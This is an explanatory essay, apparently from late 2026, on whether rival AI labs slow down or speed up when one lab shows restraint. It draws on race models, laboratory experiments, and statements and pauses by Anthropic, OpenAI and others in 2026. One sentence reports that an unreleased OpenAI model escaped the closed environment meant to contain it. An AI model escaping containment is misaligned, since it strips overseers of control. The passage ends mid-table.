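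| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, then both race once level | Leader slows, then both pace once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4167 | 0.3791 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.2 | 0.3125 | 0.3219 | 0.3699 |

At a hazard of 0.9, slowing down benefits the leader if the rival will pace once it catches up, but not if the rival will keep racing. In both cases the rival races at full speed until it catches up, so the leader can't tell from its first response which case it is in. A critic who sees the rival closing the gap might conclude that restraint has failed, even when the rival is about to slow down.

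A rival that races while behind adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability. The rival's speed also encourages the leader to wait, since the leader would lose more by waiting if the rival moved slowly.

A leader may still refuse to wait if it is already far above the safety level. Stopping doesn't end the danger immediately, because the systems it has built remain unsafe until safety work catches up. If catching up would take too long, the leader does better to continue racing and keep its lead.

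The threat of escalation can also keep firms pacing. Suppose both firms pace, but each will race forever if the other departs from the agreed path. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat is credible and works whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing. When it works, neither firm carries it out, so someone who saw only the firms' restraint would not know that the threat supports it.

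Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard stays at 0.9 everywhere above the safety level, raising the speed of safety, g, from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard rises steadily with distance above that level, racing remains an equilibrium at some level of risk, however close the speed of safety comes to the firms' top speed.

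Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They say that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted society's losses. The example suggests that a little concern could be enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader does better to slow down, even against a rival that always races, if it also counts outside losses worth 11% of its own lost profits.

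### Progress that the rival can't see

So far, each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. But AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice until much later that a firm has stopped pacing. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. During the delay, the capability stays hidden and brings neither profit nor danger.

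A firm can use this delay to build a lead before its rival responds. With α, β and g as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. A firm that races in secret for that long gains a lead of 0.30, which raises its later profit by about 36% over a level race. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest delay that allows pacing is 0.09.

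Hidden progress makes no difference when the effective hazard is low enough or high enough. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms won't pace even with a very short delay. If it is at least (1 − g)α, they can pace however long the delay is, because a firm would rather avoid the danger than take the lead.

A firm may therefore benefit from letting outsiders see its internal work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator that works inside the company, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. This would help a concerned firm too, because rivals that can check the firm's progress have less reason to fear that it is racing in secret.

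### When other labs speed up instead

With more than two labs, one lab's restraint may make the others go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs that each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to capabilities research. All of them start with AI that can automate programming and are working towards AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field.

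Each lab's research adds its own danger along the way, and a disaster at any lab wipes out what every lab would have earned. If there is no disaster, each lab receives a stake B, and one also wins a prize Π. Arriving earlier raises a lab's chance of winning the prize, which I'll write as p. Its payoff is

(chance of no disaster) × (discount for waiting) × (B + Πp)

The danger from other labs multiplies a lab's whole payoff, as it did for the mining crews, so it cancels when the lab compares going faster with going slower. The lab's response to the others' speed therefore depends only on the prize.

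When one lab slows down, the others become more likely to win the prize. Each then has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to be more careful. But a head start might also be worth more to them, because it adds most to a lab's chance of winning when that chance is close to one half. With three or more evenly matched labs, each starts with a chance below one half, and another lab's slowdown moves that chance closer to one half.

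Near a level start, the rivals slow down after one lab's restraint if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where N is the number of labs. If Π/B is smaller, they speed up. The right-hand side is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. With two labs, the rival always slows down. If the prize is worth five times the stake, one lab's restraint slows the others in a race of three but speeds them up in a race of four.

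Suppose the prize is worth three times the stake, and use Gan's value for contest sensitivity. When two labs are level, a small lead raises a lab's payoff by 2.25% per month. If one lab slows down enough to raise the other's chance of winning to 55%, the other's gain from a lead falls to 2.10% per month, so it slows down too. When four labs are level, the gain is 2.41% per month. If one of them slows down and raises the others' chances from 25% to 28% each, their gain rises to 2.47%, so they speed up.

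### One lab's restraint against a common rule

Gan's main numerical example has three labs and a prize worth three times the stake, which is exactly the borderline case. The other labs therefore don't respond to a very small slowdown by one lab, but they slow down if it makes a large one.

The calibration is illustrative. Gan takes two of its main figures, an 18-month race and a 75% chance of disaster at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the strength of the contest, choosing a value that makes racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research.

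The table compares restraint by one lab with a rule that binds all three.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share of the other two | Chance of disaster if one lab holds back | Chance of disaster if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The first row uses the share that would be best for the three labs together. If only one lab adopts that share, the lab's chance of winning the prize falls to about 1%, and risk falls by 27% as much as it would under the common rule.

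Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab doing less research itself. If the other labs kept their research at 50%, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 61%. The other labs' response lowers it by another 4 percentage points.

A voluntary agreement among all three labs wouldn't hold in this model, because each would gain by speeding up. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least 0.083, while under a common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. (The total hazard is the hazard added up over time, and a total of 0.083 means about an 8% chance of disaster.) The thresholds differ because each racing lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and because a month's delay also lowers its chance of winning.

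Concern for others can close part of this gap. If every lab took into account all the danger its own research adds, but still competed for the prize, each would put 3.1% of its computing power into research, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 33%.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model. It could still reduce risk by making labs devote more computing power to safety. If every lab raised the safety share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the maximum possible. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would reduce the chance of disaster to 4%.

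These results depend heavily on how dangerous the race is at full speed. If the chance of disaster is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also fixes each lab's research share for the whole race, so a lab can't slow down for a while to see whether the others follow, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### When a bigger disaster doesn't deter anyone

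*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies the last step of a race, when two players could each deploy AGI and must decide whether to go first. The player that deploys it gets most of the prize if the system is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it isn't.

Suppose deployment costs $1 billion, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and the loser gets none of the prize. A disaster would cost each firm $5 billion. If the prize is also worth $5 billion, a firm expects to lose $1 billion if it deploys first and $2.5 billion if its rival does. So it deploys, even though it would be better off if neither did.

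The firm prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than $2 billion. Making the disaster ten times as costly doesn't change this, because the firm suffers the disaster no matter who deploys. The higher cost only widens the range of prizes for which the firm deploys at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region". This range runs from $2 billion to $7 billion if a disaster costs each firm $5 billion, and from $2 billion to $52 billion if it costs each firm $50 billion.

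A firm that thinks its own system is safer may move even sooner. Suppose it gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 40% chance. With a $5 billion disaster, it now prefers to go first for any prize above $1 billion. If it also counts $5 billion of harm to outsiders, it prefers to go first for any prize at all. Tan uses the term "saviour premium" for this extra reason to deploy. Social concern makes the firm more aggressive here because it wants to protect everyone from its rival's system.

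A firm could persuade its rival to wait by promising to share the prize if it wins. This increases what the rival gets by losing, which a larger disaster doesn't do. In the example with a $5 billion prize and equally safe systems, a firm making this promise alone would have to offer more than 60% of the prize. If both firms made the same promise, more than 30% would be enough.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the firm doesn't. In the paper, longer safety research makes a system more likely to be safe, so both firms could benefit from waiting together. But the calculation only compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. The cancellation is correct for that comparison, but it is weak evidence that firms would refuse to slow down at an earlier stage of the race.

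Tan contrasts this with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which looks at the choice made before a race begins. In that paper, cooperation can be stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ in what causes the danger and in what a slower firm can achieve by holding back.

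| Model | What the danger depends on | How a rival responds to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's safety precautions | Takes more precautions |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How firms split resources between speed and safety | Slows down |
| Fudenberg and Koh | How far the more advanced firm is above the safety level | Catches up, then paces or keeps racing |
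| Gan | Every lab's research during the race | Slows down or speeds up, depending on the prize and the number of labs |
| Tan | Whether the system is safe when someone deploys it | Deploys first |

A leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make everyone safe for a while by slowing down, because a rival that is behind adds no danger. In Gan's model, labs that are behind are still dangerous. Gan's assumption seems more realistic if a lab can cause a disaster without having the most advanced system.

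Openness also has opposite effects in the two models, because firms use the information differently. More information raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' older model, where each team makes a single choice and learning that a rival is close behind gives it a reason to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more information helps firms pace themselves, because they can see when a rival speeds up and punish it later.

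Publishing the research itself has a stronger effect in Gan's model. If every lab shared all its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so some racing would remain.

The size of the leader's advantage could also matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two countries that can either pause or race towards AI far beyond human abilities. Both race if they are close together and aren't afraid enough of losing control of AI. If they are more afraid, there may be one equilibrium in which both pause and another in which both race. With a larger gap, the leader may pause while the other country keeps racing, because the leader has room to be careful and the other still hopes to overtake it. If losing control would be harmful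 enough, both pause.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of going first can make firms deploy AI too early, but that a firm may also hold back to learn from its rival's experience. If a rival is holding back for this reason, a concerned firm that delays its own release deprives the rival of the experience it was waiting to learn from.

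## How have rivals responded in experiments, in other industries and among AI labs?

The best responses in the earlier sections assume that a rival cares only about its own payoff and correctly works out how to maximise it. People also copy each other, return favours and hold grudges. Experimenters can measure how much this matters in laboratory markets, because they set the payoffs and therefore know the best response.

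### Price markets and quantity markets in the laboratory

In *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, Suetens and Potters (2007) reexamined four experiments in which people played the part of firms: Fouraker and Siegel (1963); Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000); Davis (2002); and Altavilla, Luini and Sbriglia (2006). Each experiment included both quantity markets and price markets.

The table shows the average price in each market as a score. A score of 0 means the equilibrium price, and 1 means the price that would maximize the sellers' combined profit. A negative score means the sellers competed harder than in equilibrium. These results come from the versions in which players learned the most about their competitors' choices and profits.

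| Experiment | Sellers | Quantity markets | Price markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouraker and Siegel | 2 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| Fouraker and Siegel | 3 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| Huck and colleagues | 4 | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Davis | 4 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Altavilla and colleagues | 2 | −1.88 | 0.08 |

The score was higher in the price markets every time. When players had less information, it was also higher in every experiment except Davis's, where it was lower, but that difference could have been due to chance.

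The experiment in the last row uses the running example's demand system with γ = 0.5. In the units used here, theory predicts a price of 0.400 if the firms choose quantities and 0.333 if they choose prices. The actual prices were about 0.21 and 0.35, so buyers paid less in the quantity markets, the opposite of the prediction. A price of 0.21 means that each quantity-setter sold about 0.53 units on average, although the best response to a rival selling 0.53 is only 0.37. A concerned firm that counted on its rival to cut output would have done badly in that market.

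One possible reason is that players who can see who earned the most in the last round may copy that player, who in a quantity market is usually the one that produced the most. Another is that in most of these experiments, both the equilibrium price and the equilibrium quantity were near the bottom of the range that players could choose from. Someone choosing at random would therefore look cooperative in a price market and aggressive in a quantity market. Neither explanation involves the slope of the best response, so these experiments can't show that the slope made the difference.

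### The same game with opposite slopes

Potters and Suetens (2009) ran a cleaner test in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, putting 110 students at Tilburg University into 55 pairs. In each of 30 paid rounds, both students in a pair chose a number between 0 and 28, and the instructions didn't mention prices or quantities.

If both chose the equilibrium number, 14, each earned about 28 points. If they cooperated fully, each earned about 42. These payoffs were the same for every pair, and only the slope differed. In about half of the pairs, a student's best response rose by 0.3 for every unit the partner added, and in the others it fell by 0.3. (In some versions a higher number helped the partner and in others a lower one did, but this made no significant difference, so the averages below combine them.)

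On a scale where 0 is equilibrium and 1 is full cooperation, cooperation averaged 0.45 with the upward slope and 0.20 with the downward slope. Eleven pairs in each group reached full cooperation and maintained it almost to the end, but reaching it took an average of 7 rounds with the upward slope and 14 with the downward slope. Most of the gap in cooperation came from the other pairs, which averaged 0.20 with the upward slope and −0.08 with the downward slope.

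To see why, suppose a higher number helps the partner, and one student cooperates fully by choosing 25.5 while the other chooses the best response. With the upward slope, that response is 17.4, which is above the equilibrium number, so the pair as a whole looks fairly cooperative, with a score of 0.65. With the downward slope, the best response is 10.6, and the pair's score is only 0.35.

The students' reactions to each other from one round to the next were more surprising. With the upward slope, a student whose partner went up by 10 went up by about 3.1 in the next round, almost exactly the best response. With the downward slope, the best response to the same increase was to go down by 3, but students went up by about 1.4. Even in the pairs that never reached full cooperation, students on average barely reacted to their partner's changes when the slope was downward.

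Potters and Suetens attribute this to reciprocity, since some people respond to kindness with kindness and to unkindness with unkindness. If the strawberry grower reciprocates, it may respond to the cooperative's extra crates by supplying more of its own, even though this costs the grower money.

I wouldn't conclude from this that firms never retreat. The students met the same partner 30 times, so an angry reply could also teach the partner to act differently in later rounds, which the one-day strawberry market doesn't have. They also earned about €9 each, and a company that loses millions by standing firm may calculate more carefully. None of them had publicly committed to a concern for anyone else, so a student could hope to change an aggressive partner's mind, unlike a firm facing a cooperative with a fixed charter.

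The difference in cooperation also depends on whether people know when the game will end. In *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (Mermer, Müller and Suetens, 2016), 160 students played the same two games, but after each round there was a 90% chance of another. Students changed partners after each game and played at least 20 games. This time, average choices did not differ significantly between the two games.

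This average combined two opposing effects. Students chose full cooperation more often when the slope was downward, probably because it was less risky. A player who cooperates fully while their partner takes the greatest possible advantage earns 10.7 points with the downward slope but only 5.9 with the upward one. But pairs that failed to reach full cooperation tended to be less cooperative with the downward slope, as in the earlier experiment. In the published version, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), the advantage of the downward slope appears in the first rounds of each game and then fades, because players follow a partner's cooperative moves more readily when the slope is upward.

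Companies seldom know which year of competition will be the last, so the later experiment seems closer to their situation. As in the earlier experiment, the estimated responses were positive for both slopes and larger when the slope was upward. The theory seems right about the difference between the two modes, but its prediction of a real retreat may be wrong when people meet repeatedly.

### People in an AI race

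Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people for a race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reused the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* and set out its payoffs. Unsafe development earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

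Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright, with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. The other player can then expect about 9 points by staying Safe, or 54 by also choosing Unsafe once, which restores the tie. So matching the rival gives a higher expected score even when the maximum risk is high.

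Players did tend to match their opponent's previous move. Among players who were level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Matching also helps the concerned player, because a Safe move makes the opponent more likely to play Safe.

A player's position also mattered, though the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate is barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the combined estimates give a slight effect in the opposite direction. The paper's title therefore fits players who had been careful better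 than those who were already taking risks.

Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect people's choices. The data supported neither. They found the reactions to opponents and to race position only when they explored the data afterwards, so another experiment should test these before anyone relies on them.

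The setback also differs from the danger in the last section's models because it affects only the player who took the risks, and only if that player wins or ties. A player too far behind to win can choose Unsafe at no risk, and some of the players who took more risks when behind may have noticed this. In a race where a disaster would ruin everyone, players who are behind would be in danger too, so the experiment can't show whether shared danger would make rivals more careful.

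### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the race through seven endpoints (online access points to particular models). They first tested whether the models understood the game by asking 41 questions about its rules, payoffs and current state. Some models recalled the rules well but were bad at keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Their choices also changed when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or relabelled the answers, although the game stayed the same.

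The models responded to rivals in different ways. Even two models that chose Unsafe about equally often could react differently to an opponent's last move or to falling behind. In races with three to five players, the effect of a player's rank depended on the model and on the personality that the prompt gave it.

These results are weak evidence of how companies would behave. They are more useful as a warning to researchers who want to simulate AI races cheaply with language models, since a model may produce a believable share of Unsafe choices even if those choices don't depend on what happens in the race.

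### Why industry data are hard to read

Companies have far more at stake than students or chatbots, but researchers can't set companies' payoffs. In research and development (R&D), even theory doesn't settle whether a firm should do more or less when its rival does more. Potters and Suetens say that R&D choices are strategic complements (a firm does more when its rival does more) when firms learn a lot from each other's discoveries, and strategic substitutes (it does less) when they learn little. They also class patent races as substitutes and arms races as complements. People compare AI to both, which makes it hard to apply these categories to AI.

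The slope is hard to measure because a response to a rival and a response to shared conditions can produce the same spending figures. If two chipmakers both raise their research spending by 20% in the same year, one may be responding to the other, or both may expect higher demand for chips.

A researcher needs something that changes one firm's research spending without giving its rival any other reason to change its own. A new tax credit in one state might work. If a chipmaker there spends more on research because of the credit, and its rival in another state then spends more too, higher demand for chips is less likely to explain the rival's increase. But if the rival can learn from the first firm's discoveries, it may spend more because its research has become more productive rather than because it feels threatened.

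Share prices also provide evidence, but only of how investors expect rivals to respond, and investors may be wrong. When a firm announces more research, its share price should rise more if investors expect rivals to retreat than if they expect a fight.

GlaxoSmithKline's low-price strategy, mentioned in the first section, raises the same difficulty. Other drug companies followed it, but pressure for cheaper medicines in poor countries could have led them all to charge less.

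### What AI companies said in September 2026

Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals had endorsed it by evening. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed working through.

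The timing leaves little doubt that the essay prompted these statements. Musk's is the most striking, because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But a company can easily agree in public without changing its speed.

The companies also had reasons to agree that were unrelated to Anthropic. Members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Altman said the shift to safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their call for a slowdown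 would look like an attempt to get regulation that suited them.

Some of what looks like a response to the essay began before it was published. Altman's announcement that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do, came out the same day as the essay, but he had given the interview the day before. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had already paused its frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it.

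In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development when necessary. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The statement says competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei's essay therefore reached companies where many people already held similar views.

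### What they did next

Anthropic had committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. The White House Accord of September 29 then called for similar steps across the industry (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic's example may have helped, but the government brought six companies together and gave them all the same new reason to act. The Accord is therefore weak evidence of how rivals would have responded to Anthropic alone.

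Agreeing on a common speed has been harder. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, which expected the company to discover how hard it would be to get every developer to agree. OpenAI also kept launching models, including GPT-6 Cyber in early November, but a launch is little evidence about pacing because it reflects what a company built earlier, not how fast it is working now.

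In the clearest slowdown by one company, Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

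Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

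A rival deciding how to respond should care more about the days than the weeks. A rival that believes Anthropic has lost six weeks may see a chance to pull ahead, or feel able to slow down too, but one that believes Anthropic has lost three days has almost no reason to respond.

Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if Anthropic continues the practice the whole time AI is taking over AI research. In that case, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

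OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, so they were probably not a reply to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI called for a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reported that OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, which was a real competitive setback. That pause might have been a reply to Amodei's essay, but it might equally have continued what OpenAI began in August.

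### Does a careful lab's progress speed up the others?

Anthropic's strategy relies on rivals following its example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, safety practices are strategic complements, and one firm's concern leads to more concern from its rivals.

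Rivals may also match a leader's speed. Amodei accepts that leading makes it easier to pull other companies upward, but also that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic causes others both to race and to copy its safety practices, a poor trade because those practices fall far short of what is needed. Mowshowitz also doubts some of the hiring evidence, because candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise a practice that had little effect on their decision.

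Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when one country or company races, its opponents become more likely to race too. This is plausible and fits the way people copied each other in the AI race experiment, but the paper does not measure the effect. Amodei's admission is stronger evidence because it goes against Anthropic's interests, but he does not say how much faster the others went.

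### Common news and secret plans

AI companies may slow down together without any of them responding to the others, because they read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and answer to the same government. They may speed up together for the same reasons, for example when a new training method works. Similarly, two cafés on the same street may both close early because of a storm warning, and someone who saw only the closing times might think that one had copied the other.

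In the models, a firm that hides its progress can race ahead before its rival notices, but AI companies have also kept quiet about slowing down. OpenAI disclosed its September pause in November. Anthropic announced its delay at the end of the month in which training was due to start. Rivals can't respond to restraint they don't know about, so the lack of a visible response before these announcements doesn't show how they respond to restraint.

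Better evidence would come from an accident that affected only one lab. Suppose a fire closed a lab's largest data centre for two months, and everyone knew about it. If the other labs then moved computing power from capabilities research to safety, this would suggest they slow down when a rival does. If they moved it the other way, this would suggest they try to take advantage. Someone would have to see how each lab uses its computing power, which evaluators working inside the companies might be able to do.

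They would also have to watch for long enough, because if Fudenberg and Koh are right, a rival that is behind will race until it catches up, even if it intends to slow down afterwards. Anthropic's announcement was only days old in early December 2026, and any response to it from a lab that was behind could look like escalation for months.

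## Which mode best fits rivalry over frontier AI?

AI companies compete in quantities, in prices and in a race all at once, so no single mode fits. They lease data centres years ahead, sell the use of their models at prices they can change overnight, and race to build a more capable model than anyone else has. In the same month, a rival may respond to one of these moves by cutting back and to another by competing harder.

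An airline has a similar mix of choices. It orders planes years before they fly, changes its fares several times a day, and may race another airline to open a new route. Four tests help to match each choice with a mode:

- What firms commit to earliest. Rivals take an early, binding choice as given and fit their later choices around it.
- How fast firms can change each choice. An airline can match a fare by lunchtime but needs years to match a fleet.
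- How long a lead lasts. Being first on a route is worth little if a rival starts flying it next week.
- How much of the reward goes to whoever is first. If the first airline gets the airport's only free landing slot, the contest is a race. If both end up sharing the passengers, it is an ordinary market.

The table gives rough answers for AI companies.

| | Computing capacity | Access to models | Frontier capability |
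|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead firms commit | Years | Days | Months |
| How long an advantage lasts | Until rivals' data centres open | Until rivals change their prices | Days to months so far |
| Reward for being first | Small | Small | A temporary premium, perhaps much more later |
| Closest mode | Quantities | Prices | A race with repeated prizes |

### How early capacity changes price competition

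AI companies post prices, but they build capacity first, which in Kreps and Scheinkman's model leads to the same result as quantity competition.

For example, suppose each of the two strawberry growers has brought 400 crates to market and now posts a price. At $4, buyers take all 800 crates. A grower who cuts the price to $3.90 still has only 400 crates to sell, and earns $40 less. A grower who raises it to $5 sells only the 300 crates that buyers still want after buying the other grower's 400, and earns $1,500 instead of $1,600. So both stay at $4, the price they would get if they chose only quantities.

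If the growers could pick berries to order instead, a grower charging $3.90 would win every buyer, sell 810 crates and earn $3,159. The other would then undercut that price, and they would keep undercutting each other until neither made a profit.

Too much capacity brings back some of this price war. If each grower brought 600 crates, no pair of prices would be stable. Each grower would have to vary its price unpredictably and would earn $900 on average.

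Kreps and Scheinkman's result requires capacity to cost something, even if only a little. Firms must also know how much buyers want, see each other's capacity before setting prices, and be unable to produce beyond their own. *On the Relationship Between Quantity Precommitment and Cournot Games* finds a similar link when products differ, under conditions that cover commonly used demand curves. Tasnádi and Bakó, in *The Kreps-Scheinkman Game in Mixed Duopolies*, extend the result to a private firm competing with a public one, so it can hold even when a rival has goals beyond profit.

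### Do chips and data centres meet the conditions?

Computing capacity is expensive, and AI companies commit to it early. Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that is due after 2030. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that some power contracts run for 20 years, about four times as long as the chip leases.

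Anthropic can't easily back out of its contracts for computing capacity. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Rivals can read the filing, so they have some idea of how much capacity Anthropic will have.

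Capacity also appears to limit what the labs can sell. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it cut prices and raised its rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic credited both changes to the model's greater efficiency. A company with plenty of idle chips would have less need for such caps.

But capacity isn't as fixed as a truckload of strawberries. In July, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 work on its own efficiency. The work cut the cost of serving the model by 20% and made text generation over 15% more efficient, according to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*. If the two gains multiply, the same chips can do about 44% more work.

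A lab can also move chips from research to customers, or rent more. If firms can exceed their capacity at some extra cost per unit, the price moves from Cournot's level towards Bertrand's as that extra cost falls. For example, if the growers could buy extra crates at $2 each, neither could keep the price at $4 for long.

Uncertain demand may be a bigger problem. Kreps and Scheinkman mention a conjecture, suggested by many colleagues, that uncertain demand would change their result dramatically. Anthropic is signing contracts that run to 2045, and nobody knows how much AI people will want to buy by then.

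Quantity competition therefore seems to fit best over about a year, when the data centres already exist and nobody can quickly add many more. Over a few weeks, prices matter more if some chips are idle. Over a decade, firms can build as much as they like.

### What rivals do when a lab builds more

Suppose a concerned lab adds capacity so that more people can use its models. If quantity competition is the right description, its rivals respond by building less. With γ = 0.5, as in the running example, a rival builds a quarter of a unit less for each unit the lab adds. If the lab instead builds less, the rival makes up a quarter of the difference.

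The rival responds more strongly to the lab's orders when chips are scarce. Suppose each extra unit of capacity that either firm orders raises the cost of every unit by 0.2. For each unit the lab adds, the rival then gives up 0.29 of a unit instead of 0.25, because the lab's orders make the rival's more expensive. If chipmakers are already selling all they can make, any chip the lab doesn't buy goes to another buyer, though not necessarily another AI lab. TechNode Global reports that the head of Singapore's central bank sees competition for scarce chips and energy, and a rising cost per unit of computing.

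Some rivals are also suppliers. Google develops its own models, but it will receive at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic for computing. If Anthropic expands, Google may lose customers but earn more from selling computing. The expansion might not lower Google's profit, in which case it isn't aggressive towards Google, and Google has no reason to fight it.

The best objection to the quantity reading is that no firm seems to be retreating. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* says the five largest US technology firms made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. Growing demand could hide a retreat, since a firm might build four data centres instead of the five it would otherwise have built, and still be expanding. But firms would also build this much if they thought they needed computing capacity to compete in a race.

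### A price war with several causes

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) lists the two companies' price changes from June to October 2026 and sees a clear tit-for-tat. The table also includes a Google price cut reported in 每日经济新闻's *多家美国人工智能公司密集宣布降价* (2026) and an OpenAI cut reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

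| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
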